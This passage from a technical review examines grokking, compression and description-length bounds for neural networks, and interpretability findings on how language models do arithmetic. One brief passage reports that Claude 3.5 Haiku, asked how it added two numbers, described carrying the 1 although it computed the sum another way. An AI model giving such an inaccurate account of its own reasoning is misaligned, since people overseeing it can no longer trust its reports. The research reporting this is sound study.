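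A circuit that stores answers has to change for nearly every example added to the training set, so it needs a larger norm as the data grow. The rotation circuit needs no change because it already gives the right answer for a new sum. Storing should therefore be more efficient below some critical dataset size, and computing more efficient above it. Grokking happens above that size if the rotation circuit also takes longer to form. This reasoning resembles the two-part code of Marty and colleagues, but it uses weight norm instead of description length, and the first tracks the second only under conditions like those in Musat's theorem.

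Varma and colleagues illustrated the idea with a simulation in which an efficient circuit that strengthens slowly competes with an inefficient one that strengthens quickly. Both circuits were fixed lookup tables, and the efficient one had the test answers written into it, yet the simulation produced a typical grokking curve. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has begun to compute its answers. For modular addition, the evidence for computation comes from analysis of the weights.

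They then tested four predictions, mostly on addition modulo 113. They measured the efficiency of storing answers in networks trained on random labels, and the efficiency of computing them in networks trained on so much data that rotations supplied over 95 percent of the output. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples, while the norm needed by the networks that used rotations did not depend on the number of examples. Individual runs differed widely, though, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some that used rotations.

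Varma and colleagues predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. They trained networks on all the sums until they were perfect, then continued with only a subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the omitted sums fell almost to zero, even though the remaining examples all fit the rule. They call this *ungrokking*. The collapse set in sharply around a particular dataset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this too, because stronger decay penalizes the memorizing and rule-computing circuits alike.

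The theory also allowed, but did not require, that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size could settle into a lasting mixture of stored and computed answers. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, at least six settled at middling accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83 percent. These datasets were somewhat larger than the estimated critical size, so the critical size for this task is at most about 10,000 bits of answers.

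Ungrokking is strong evidence for the efficiency account, because few other explanations of grokking predict it. It also shows that architecture alone does not determine how compact a trained network is, since the same network used a general rule when it had many examples to fit and gradually returned to stored answers when it had few.

### A race between storing and computing

The efficiency account explains where training ends up, but a network groks only if it stores the answers before it finds the rule. Song and Ye treat this as a question of which process is faster. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime p, using half of all pairs. The generalization time is the number of epochs until 99 percent of the answers to new pairs are right. The memorization time is the number of epochs that a network of the same size needs to fit random data with the same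 information content.

That content is

K = n log₂ V,

for n training examples and a vocabulary of V symbols, here the p numbers plus a division sign and an equals sign. For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, since nothing can be divided by zero. Half of them is n = 6,328, and log₂ 115 is about 6.85, so K is about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store them.

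One might expect networks above this size to memorize first and grok later, and networks below it to either find the rule or fail. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that did well on both training pairs and new ones were slightly smaller than the estimated size needed to store the table. If the measured capacity is right, these networks must have found something more compact than the table.

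But many networks large enough to store the table also generalized without delay. For p = 107, storing the table takes about 49,000 parameters. At 137,000 parameters, at least one of ten runs still reached high accuracy on new pairs as soon as it did on the training pairs.

Memorization times suggest why. They depended almost entirely on f, the share of a network's capacity that the answers would fill, and followed

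T_mem ≈ 12.1 e^(11.1f).

A network with twice the capacity it needs (f = 0.5) would take about 3,100 epochs to memorize the answers, while one with ten times the capacity it needs would take about 37. Generalization time fell more slowly with size, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Smaller networks can therefore learn the rule before they could have memorized the answers, whereas large ones memorize the answers first. Across ten primes, the size at which grokking became consistent closely tracked the size at which memorization and generalization would take equally long, though it was typically about a third smaller.

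Song and Ye fitted these trends to primes from 97 to 139 and predicted that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok consistently, meaning in all ten runs. The actual limit was somewhat higher. Some sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. At p = 199, 157 of 190 runs generalized without any delay, 30 generalized after a delay, and three were unclear. At least one run generalized without a delay at every size tested, even at 10 million parameters, over 50 times what the table needs.

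Song and Ye's accuracy measurements may hide some short delays. They left dropout on when scoring the training pairs and turned it off when scoring new ones, so a network may have fitted its training pairs earlier than the measurements show. With random labels, memorization appeared two to fourteen times faster when scored without dropout. Even so, spare capacity is a poor predictor of what a network will do, which gives premise 3 some support.

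### A slow slide toward smaller weights

In Varma and colleagues' account, weight decay causes a network to switch from stored answers to computed ones. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved how a small amount of decay can produce the delay before this switch. An overparameterized network usually has a continuous range of weight settings that fit the training data equally well. Training with weak decay first takes the weights to some point in this range, almost as if there were no decay. The weights then move along the range toward a smaller norm over a time of about 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay.

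Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (4, 0) and must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2. Ordinary training moves them by the shortest path to a solution, (3, −1). Weight decay then moves them along the line of solutions to (1, 1), which reduces their squared norm from 10 to 2. The training error stays close to zero during this second phase, but the model's predictions for other inputs change.

In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20 × 20 table of numbers in which every row was a mixture of three basic rows. The model quickly fitted the visible half but got the hidden half wrong. As its norm fell, all but three of its independent components faded, and it recovered the hidden entries. Such a table can be specified with 111 numbers, compared with about 200 visible entries, so in this case reducing the norm also shortened the description.

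The theorem does not guarantee this in general. It covers only optimization, not accuracy on new data. It guarantees only that the weights approach a point where the norm has no downhill slope along the set of solutions, and that point need not have the smallest possible norm. It also excludes classification tasks that a network can fit perfectly, because without decay the weights would grow forever on those tasks. Modular arithmetic, as most researchers set it up, is such a task.

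### Grokking without weight decay

Networks can grok classification tasks without weight decay. Power and colleagues produced their best-known run without it, although in other experiments it more than halved the data that networks needed. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their networks without weight decay or some other regularization. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced this kind of failure to grok to rounding errors.

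Once all the training answers are right, the easiest way to lower the loss is to multiply all the output scores by a growing factor, which changes no answer. Converting the scores to probabilities involves adding up their exponentials, and in 32-bit arithmetic, anything smaller than about one ten-millionth is lost to rounding when added to 1. When the right answer's score leads the others by more than about 16, the others are rounded away and the computed loss is exactly zero. The right answer's score then contributes no correction to the weights, and learning stalls before the network has found the rule.

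Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked on three standard tasks, including addition modulo 113, without regularization, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each training step that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalized without a long delay. Encoding each number as a short random string of bits, which made the sums harder to memorize, also removed the delay.

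The change from storing to computing therefore does not require a falling norm. The efficiency account may survive in a modified form. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking without weight decay left their explanation incomplete, and suggested that gradient descent itself favors the same circuits that weight decay does. Nobody has shown that it favors them for the reason the account gives. In Song and Ye's experiments, networks also grokked consistently at zero weight decay for at least two of six primes, but dropout may have helped.

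### Does a network need weight decay to keep its rule?

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) studied what weight decay does after a network has grokked. Xu trained a two-layer transformer with about 150,000 weights on 50 strings of brackets. At each position in a string, the network had to state how many brackets were still open. It grokked in every run with weight decay and in none without it. Xu then took a network that had already grokked and continued training it with different amounts of weight decay.

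| Weight decay after grokking | Accuracy on new strings | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| Half | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| Unchanged | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| Double | 98.5% | 14.3 |

Once weight decay was removed, the weights stopped shrinking and their norm grew to more than two and a half times that of the run that kept decay, yet the network kept nearly all its accuracy. Xu's interpretation is that weight decay drives compression after grokking but does not drive generalization. However, no control network in this setting reached the general solution without decay, so decay seems to have been necessary for finding the solution, even though the network hardly needed it afterwards.

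"Compression" here means a smaller norm and a change in how the network encodes the bracket count. With weight decay, a linear readout recovered the count less well from the network's internal state, though a small neural network recovered it almost perfectly in every condition. Xu did not measure the description length of the network's function, and a trained network's norm is a poor estimate of it, since the norm more than doubled while the network's behavior hardly changed.

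Removing weight decay left the rule in place, but in ungrokking, which was tested on a different task, removing most of the training data destroyed it. Varma and colleagues kept weight decay on in their ungrokking experiments, so it could favor the table once the table needed only small weights. These experiments don't show whether a network would also lose its rule on a small dataset without decay.

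### How far does this carry over?

Modular arithmetic is an extreme case, with one exact rule, very little data and no noise. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation requires two separate kinds of circuit, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and arithmetic, each at its own speed and often in several stages, so the separate changes could add up to smooth overall progress.

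*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking with images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. But producing it on the non-arithmetic tasks required unusual settings, such as small datasets and very large starting weights, which make a network fit its training data quickly but generalize poorly.

Pretraining a language model differs in a more basic way, because the model sees most of its text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints from the training of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low, and compared this with scores on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. The model did not grok at a single moment, but within matched groups of training texts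 and test questions, test scores rose some time after the loss on the texts had settled. The delay was longer for harder material.

Li and colleagues also tracked which experts the model used for each text. After the loss settled, similar texts used increasingly similar sequences of experts. They interpret this as a shift from separate storage toward shared computation, the kind of change described in step 4. But the same experts can perform different computations on two texts. They also note that a low loss does not prove that a text has been stored.

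Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections to Li and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each saved stage before testing it, so the delay may not come from pretraining alone, and they had no held-out examples of the training task. To build a closer analogue of the original experiments, Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated the pairs whose crucial phrase had appeared word for word in the training text from the pairs whose phrase had not.

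For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on the familiar phrases before the unfamiliar ones. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced such a large gap. During the delay, the number of bits the models needed to encode the unfamiliar phrases fell substantially for most of the rules, then changed little afterward. So the models were learning regularities that applied beyond the exact wording they had seen.

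The result still differs considerably from grokking. Muckatira and colleagues kept only rules for which the gap was statistically significant in at least two of three runs, though this excluded just one of six candidates. Phrases that occur in a training text also tend to contain more common words, and random divisions don't control for that. The models may therefore have done better on those phrases without having stored any of them. Accuracy on unseen phrases also began to improve within the first 2,000 training steps, long before the models could have fitted all their data.

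Song and Ye's race gives a reason to expect little classic grokking in pretraining. A model that sees far more text than it can store can't memorize all of it before finding rules that apply to the whole. A delayed change from stored to computed answers is more plausible for narrow material that recurs often enough to be stored, such as a set of worked sums copied across many web pages. This is a conjecture, because it extends measurements on small transformers to very different models and data.

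## How small can trained networks be shown to be?

Finding a short description of a trained network establishes premise 3 for that network, however many parameters it has. If a search fails, the premise remains open, because a short description may exist in a code that nobody has tried. Measured sizes are therefore upper bounds on the length of the shortest description, and they support premise 3 when they are smaller than the table that the network would otherwise need.

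### Shrinking the weights

Pruning sets many of a network's weights to zero and stores only the rest. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits. Both produce a smaller file for a network that behaves roughly like the original.

Two other methods train the network to have a short description. One trains it inside a random subspace, fixing random starting weights θ₀ and a large random matrix P and training only a short list of numbers w. The full weights are θ = θ₀ + Pw. A short seed for a random number generator reproduces θ₀ and P, so w makes up most of the description. The other method, the *variational code*, learns a range for each weight instead of an exact value. A weight that can vary widely without hurting the network's performance then takes very few bits to describe.

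*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these methods with a plain list of the training labels. Its figures for pruning, quantization and random subspaces come from earlier publications.

| Description | MNIST digits (bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR10 photographs (bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 199,000 | – | 166,000 | – |
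| Raw 32-bit weights | 8.6 million | 98.4% | 428 million | 92.9% |
| Pruned and quantized weights | 400,000 | 98.4% | 14 million | 93.3% |
| Random subspace | 9,280 | 90% | 92,800 | 70% |
| Variational code | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

Pruning and quantization cut the weights to a twentieth or a thirtieth of their raw size. The compressed weights still took up twice as much space as the list of labels for digits, and more than eighty times as much for photographs, so this evidence alone doesn't rule out that the networks were lookup tables.

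The random subspace gives much smaller sizes. The digit network has 290 trained numbers of 32 bits each, or about 9,300 bits. But the table counts only its weights, and a fair comparison must add the bits needed to correct its mistakes. If the network was also right on 90 percent of the training digits, corrections would take about 47,000 bits, for a total of about 56,000, still well below the 199,000 for the list. The same calculation for photographs gives about 184,000 bits, which is more than the list for the photographs takes.

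The variational figures already include corrections. For digits, the weights and corrections together take up a ninth as much space as the list, and the network is right 98.2 percent of the time. This is good evidence that a compact network can do the task. For photographs, the code is also shorter than the list, but the network is far less accurate than an ordinary one. On random labels, which the same network could fit with ordinary training, the variational method produced a network that guessed uniformly and had no information in its weights.

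Both methods apply to networks trained to have short descriptions. Ordinary training may produce a network with a much longer description, even when a compact network for the same task exists.

### Coding the labels while the network learns

*Prequential coding* (from "predictive sequential") avoids describing the weights at all. Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of a set of images to a receiver:

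1. Both have the images, the same untrained network, the same training procedure and the same random seed. Only the sender has the labels.
2. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in a plain code, at log₂ 10 or about 3.3 bits each for ten classes.
3. Both train their networks on that batch and end up with identical weights.
4. The sender transmits the next batch in a code based on the network's predictions, so labels that the network predicts confidently and correctly take very few bits.
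5. Both train again on all the labels sent so far, and the process repeats.

At the end, the receiver has every label and can train the final network without being sent any weights. The total number of bits sent is therefore an upper bound on the number needed to describe the labels and the network together, given the images and the training program.

Blier and Ollivier got their shortest descriptions with this code, and the networks that produced them were also the most accurate. The network trained on photographs needed about 1,000 images before its predictions beat the plain code, and 5,000 before its total code length did. By the end, its code was about a quarter as long as the list of labels.

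The receiver can't use the 45,300 bits without the CIFAR10 training images, which take up more than a billion bits uncompressed. A program that stored every training image and gave each new image the label of the most similar stored one would also have a short prequential code, if it was usually right. So a short code is strong evidence that the network quickly learns patterns in the labels, but much weaker evidence that the finished network is small.

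Subtracting the bits that the finished network would need for the same labels isolates the network's share. Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity this way. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) subtracts the loss on test data instead, so it counts only what the network learned about new examples.

The size of a network can also differ greatly from the amount of structure in its data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines this amount as the length of the program in the shortest two-part code, considering only programs that finish within a time limit. Uniformly random data have almost no structure in this sense, since a very short program can state that all outcomes are equally likely. But a network that has memorized such data has a long description.

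### What a short description guarantees

Wilson's bound on the error on new data also holds if the length L of a network's description replaces its Kolmogorov complexity, in any code that someone fixes before seeing the training data. Researchers call it an Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. With n independent training examples and probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

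The proof starts with a single network chosen before the examples are drawn. The chance that its error on n random examples falls more than t below its true error is at most e^(−2nt²). But training selects the network using the examples, so the bound has to hold for all possible networks at once. We therefore give each network a share δ·2^(−L) of the total risk δ. By the Kraft–McMillan inequality, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−L) and solving for t gives the bound.

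For the random-subspace network trained on digits, L = 9,280, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, so the square root is 0.23. If this network gets 10 percent of the training digits wrong, it almost certainly gets no more than 33 percent of new ones wrong. The bound is informative, because guessing would get 90 percent wrong. For the pruned photograph network, L is 14 million and n is 50,000, so the square root is about 9.9 and the bound limits the gap to 990 percentage points. The gap can never exceed 100 points, so this bound is *vacuous*, even though the network is right on 93.3 percent of new images.

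A bound on the error rate can be informative only if the description length L is below 2n/ln 2 bits, or about 2.9 bits per example. A list of labels in ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits per example, so any informative bound for such a task implies that the description is shorter than the list. A description can be shorter than the list and still give an uninformative bound, as a 150,000-bit description of the photograph network would.

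### Bounds for language models

The bound is harder to apply to language models for two reasons. Their loss grows without limit as the probability they assign to the correct token approaches zero. The tokens in a document also depend on one another, while the bound assumes independent examples.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by mixing a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss on any token. They solved the second by treating each whole document as one example. They trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 9 billion tokens of web text. A second version combined a random subspace with low-rank updates, in which the change to each large weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices.

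| Network | Bits per token on new text | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 |
| Compressed training | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | – |

The guarantee for the compressed network was the first informative one for a language model, but the network produced mostly ungrammatical text. Compressed networks with up to 849 million parameters had slightly better guarantees, so a larger network does not necessarily need a longer description.

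The ordinary network is small compared with its training data, even though its bound is empty. At 32 bits each, its weights take about 4 billion bits, roughly a tenth of the 39 billion or so that the training text would take even in a code based on the trained network's predictions. The bound is empty because there are far fewer documents than tokens.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the bound that counts tokens as examples. This allowed much longer descriptions of a model, so rounding the weights of published models compressed them enough. The paper tested Meta's LLaMA 2 models on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

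| Model | Size at 2 bits per weight | Limit at 2 bits per weight | Limit at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14 billion bits | 4.28 bits per token | 4.49 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 26 billion bits | 4.52 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 140 billion bits | 6.14 | 7.33 |

If each token carries one unpredictable bit, the low estimate used for Llama 3 8B, the text is about 86 times as large as the rounded 7B model. Even before compression, the text is more than ten times as large as the model's 16-bit weights.

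The guarantee applies only to newly drawn next tokens for contexts in the collection, not to new contexts. Predicting these tokens still requires some generalization, because many contexts allow several plausible next words.

Lotfi and colleagues also computed the bound for lookup tables that stored how often every token followed every sequence of k tokens. They compared these tables with compressed GPT-2 networks that could see the same number of preceding tokens. The cells in the results table show the bound in bits per token.

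| Preceding tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 network | 13.9 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Lookup table | 11.3 | 10.5 | 15.3 | 22.4 | – |

The table has the better guarantee for very short contexts. As contexts get longer, the table needs more and more entries, while the network keeps improving. This is direct evidence against one simple kind of table. But the tables were a weak comparison, because they guessed uniformly when a sequence was unfamiliar. A table that fell back on shorter sequences would do better.

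In another experiment, the researchers trained one GPT-2 network on sequences of whole numbers generated by short formulas and another on random sequences of whole numbers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the network trained on random sequences lost its accuracy much sooner. Measuring how much rounding a network tolerates before losing accuracy may therefore help to tell computed answers from stored ones, at least for networks trained on only one kind of data.

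### Does the description grow as fast as the network?

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) examines how such guarantees change as models grow. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at points in training where the model had seen about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio gives roughly the best predictions for a fixed amount of computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a similar ratio, about 21.

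Their bound depends mainly on the length of the description per training token. At 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes 0.15 bits per token. A typical gap between training and test loss is then at most about 2.6 bits per token. The loss itself is about 2.9 bits per token, and a bound of about 16 would be uninformative. Most of the 2.6 bits comes from the cap on the worst possible prediction, not from any measured failure to generalize.

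Finzi and colleagues also applied prequential coding to the text. They added up how much worse the model predicted each token when it first met it than it would have at the end of training. This gave an estimated description length of about

6 × 10⁵ × √N bits

for a model with N parameters. The amount of training text grows in proportion to N, so by this estimate the model's description becomes an ever smaller fraction of its text. The table compares the formula with rounding every weight to 4 bits.

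| Parameters | Training tokens | Weights at 4 bits | Prequential estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 4 billion bits | 19 billion bits |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 40 billion bits | 60 billion bits |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 400 billion bits | 190 billion bits |

For a model with a billion parameters, the prequential estimate is longer than the raw 16-bit weights and therefore useless. It becomes shorter than the 4-bit weights only at 20 to 30 billion parameters, which is larger than any model in the study, so the last row is an extrapolation. The formula's exponent is also uncertain by about ±0.1.

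These estimates are not strictly upper bounds on the model's size. The total code length is an upper bound for the text and the model together, because both can be rebuilt from the code. The calculation then subtracts the length of the text's code under the finished model. If a shorter code for the text exists, this subtracts too much and makes the model look too small. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

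### Degenerate minima and rounding

Why do some networks survive coarse rounding better than others? Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, answer with the *local learning coefficient*, written λ. It measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings around a trained network shrinks as the limit on extra loss gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε it is roughly proportional to

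ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. A smaller volume takes more bits to pick out, and the number of bits grows as λ log₂(1/ε).

Suppose a network has two weights and its extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. Making ε 1,024 times smaller adds 10 bits to the description. If the extra loss is only w₁², the second weight doesn't matter. The good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2 and the same change adds only 5 bits. A minimum with directions that don't affect the loss is *degenerate*. In an ordinary minimum with d weights, λ is d/2, and in a degenerate one it can be much smaller.

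Urdshals and colleagues proved that some two-part code comes within about λ log n of the best possible length for n examples, where λ depends on how degenerate the minimum is. With a million examples, this term is about 10 bits per weight for an ordinary minimum and could be far smaller for a degenerate one. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, and it applies in the limit of very large n. The code gives short codewords to functions that take up a large volume of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose used the same idea to estimate 39 bits per weight for a small Pythia model. The theory therefore allows short descriptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network has one.

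To test the connection, they rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Within each model, the number of levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ over many stages of training (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits leave out some stages. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser relation. Removing attention heads at random changed the loss too irregularly for a comparison.

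The near-perfect fit is less convincing than it looks, because both quantities rise steadily during training and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, but the fits are to the number of levels itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. An increase of 0.5 in loss is also large for models whose loss is around 2, so the rounded network is noticeably worse than the original.

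Nobody can calculate the true λ of a large transformer. Estimates depend on the settings of the sampling method, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that these estimates may be systematically wrong. The coefficient is therefore more useful for comparing stages of one model's training than for measuring the model's size in bits. Such comparisons fit with other evidence that a network's description gets longer as it learns.

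### Regret as a measure of a network's size

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried to make prequential coding a rigorous measure of a trained network's complexity. Their measure is the *regret*: the prequential code length minus the bits that the finished network needs for its training labels. Their main theorem states that, for training without randomness,

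expected regret ≥ H(θ | X),

where H(θ | X) is the entropy of the trained weights θ given the training images X. This is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights to someone who knows the images, the training procedure and how likely each set of labels is. If training involves random choices, the theorem leaves out the bits that merely record them.

The theorem applies only if the trained network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as someone could give them after seeing the weights and the images. Networks that fit their labels poorly don't meet this condition. Yang and colleagues add that it also fails under strong memorization, when the weights almost reveal the labels. The theorem therefore excludes many of the cases that a test for lookup tables would need to cover.

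A weaker bound holds without any condition. The images and labels together determine the weights, so the entropy of the weights can't exceed the expected length of the full prequential code. The theorem improves on this bound only by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with the final trained network, which is close to zero if the network fits them confidently.

The entropy in the theorem is also a poor measure for premise 3. If every photograph had exactly one correct label, the images would determine the labels, the labels would determine the weights, and the entropy would be zero, however large the network. A complete table of the labels would also take zero bits by this measure. A useful comparison needs a code that doesn't already contain the labels.

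Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, whether the gap was measured in loss or in error rate. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08. Results for 99 networks on CIFAR-100 were similar, except that three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, and a negative number can't be an upper bound on a description length.

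Much of this correlation comes from how regret is calculated. At each step, a partly trained network is scored on how well it predicts labels it hasn't seen. Adding up those scores amounts to averaging the network's test performance over smaller training sets, so we would expect the sum to predict performance with the full set. This makes regret a practical way to estimate generalization without separate test data, but the correlation is little evidence that compression causes generalization.

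Yang and colleagues also derive guarantees on test error from the regret, but these never rule out even a network that fails every test example. This is because their code for the weights depends on which examples were used for training, so the description must also specify how the examples were split into training and test sets. Five examples can be split into three for training and two for testing in ten ways. If a network is wrong on exactly two of the five, a random split has a one in ten chance of putting both in the test set. When training is deterministic, the guarantee rules out only coincidences much rarer than this, so it can't exclude a network that fails both test examples. The same holds for any number of examples and any regret, and the version for random training has the same flaw.

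The Occam bound avoids this problem because its code is fixed before the training examples are drawn. A sufficiently short description in such a code implies generalization, but regret is not the length of such a description.

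## If a network is compact, how much structure follows?

Suppose a trained network has a description much shorter than any table of its answers, and computes those answers in an equally compact way. That is enough for step 4 of the compactness argument, but concluding that the network contains a world model or a planner also requires premise 5. A network too small to hold a full table can still be a mixture of rules, shortcuts and stored answers, and many such mixtures have short descriptions.

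### A mixed policy that fits under the bound

Take an invented task with a million questions, half of them with the answer yes and half with the answer no. The smallest table of the answers takes about a million bits. A policy can do equally well with three kinds of parts:

1. A coarse rule, 1,000 bits long, answers 80 percent of the questions correctly and leaves 200,000 mistakes.
2. A thousand narrow heuristics each recognize a small group of questions and reverse the rule's answer for that group. Each takes 60 bits and removes 150 mistakes on balance, so 50,000 mistakes remain.
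3. A hashed table of exceptions records which questions still need the opposite answer. With a compressed static function like Rosch and Ziegler's, this takes about 286,000 bits.

| Policy | Bits | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Rule and exceptions | 723,000 | 0 |
| Rule, heuristics and exceptions | 347,000 | 0 |
| Rule and heuristics | 61,000 | 50,000 |

The policy with all three parts makes no mistakes and is about a third as long as the table, but it need not contain a world model or a planner. The exceptions take up 82 percent of its bits, though 95 percent of its answers would be right without them, so whether it is mostly a table depends on whether we count bits or answers.

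Testing on new questions would reveal the exceptions. If the rule and the heuristics worked as well on new questions as on old ones, accuracy would fall from 100 to about 90 percent, because the hashed table would also reverse some correct answers at random. A stricter size limit would also reveal the exceptions, since a cap of 100,000 bits with a required accuracy of 95 percent would leave only the rule and the heuristics. But neither test would distinguish a thousand heuristics from one elaborate rule of the same length and accuracy.

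### A bag of heuristics

Addition has a short, exact rule, so it is a good task for testing which kind of mixture training produces. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. None had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were short problems such as "226 − 68 =", and the analysis used only problems the model solved correctly.

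The researchers used *activation patching* to find the parts that mattered. They ran a model on one problem but replaced the output of a single part with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this moved the model toward the second problem's answer, the part was important. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads carried the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the feed-forward layers from about the middle of the network onward produced the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity, the model kept 96 percent of its performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score.

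That figure shows where the computation happens. To find out how it works, Nikankin and colleagues looked at single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. Many responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others responded when a number was even or fell within some range. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer scored highest because many neurons raised its score. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern from a list.

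The researchers obtained causal evidence by disabling neurons. When they disabled all the neurons for one type of heuristic, accuracy on the problems it should help with fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a table of memorized sums. The knockouts are better evidence for this than the 91 percent figure, which depends on a list of patterns the researchers drew up themselves and on counting a 60 percent overlap as a match. They acknowledge that the network may not use human categories.

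They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The heuristics developed gradually, starting from the earliest stage at which the model did arithmetic well, and disabling them reduced accuracy at every stage. The heuristics showed no sign of having replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas in the grokking experiments rotations replaced stored answers. Training on general text can apparently produce a mixture of heuristics without first producing a full table of answers or ending with one clean rule.

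### Two small tables that can add

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, solves 36 + 59 along two paths. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1, although it did not compute the sum that way.

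An idealized version of such a method needs only 500 table entries to add any two numbers from 0 to 99. It divides the numbers into twenty bands of five. One table, with 400 entries, gives the range of possible sums for each pair of bands. For 35–39 and 55–59, for instance, the sum lies between 90 and 98. A second table, with 100 entries, gives the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits. Each range contains nine consecutive numbers, no two of which end in the same digit, so the two tables together determine all 10,000 sums.

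The tables take 3,600 bits, at 8 bits per range and 4 bits per digit. A table of all the sums would take about 74,000 bits by the cautious bound. A tester could therefore rule out a table of sums and correctly infer that different sums share computation, but the shared parts would be two smaller tables. The program would have no procedure for carrying and would fail if one of the numbers had three digits.

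Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the stored fact about 6 and 9 more widely than this toy program suggests. The same feature is active when the model predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 was published in 1995. When researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This table entry counts as internal structure under the definition in the opening section, because the model reuses it for very different inputs.

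### Addition on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found what looks more like a single algorithm in Llama 3.1 8B and in two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent.

They proposed that a model represents each number a by its position on a generalized helix, with nine coordinates:

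a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

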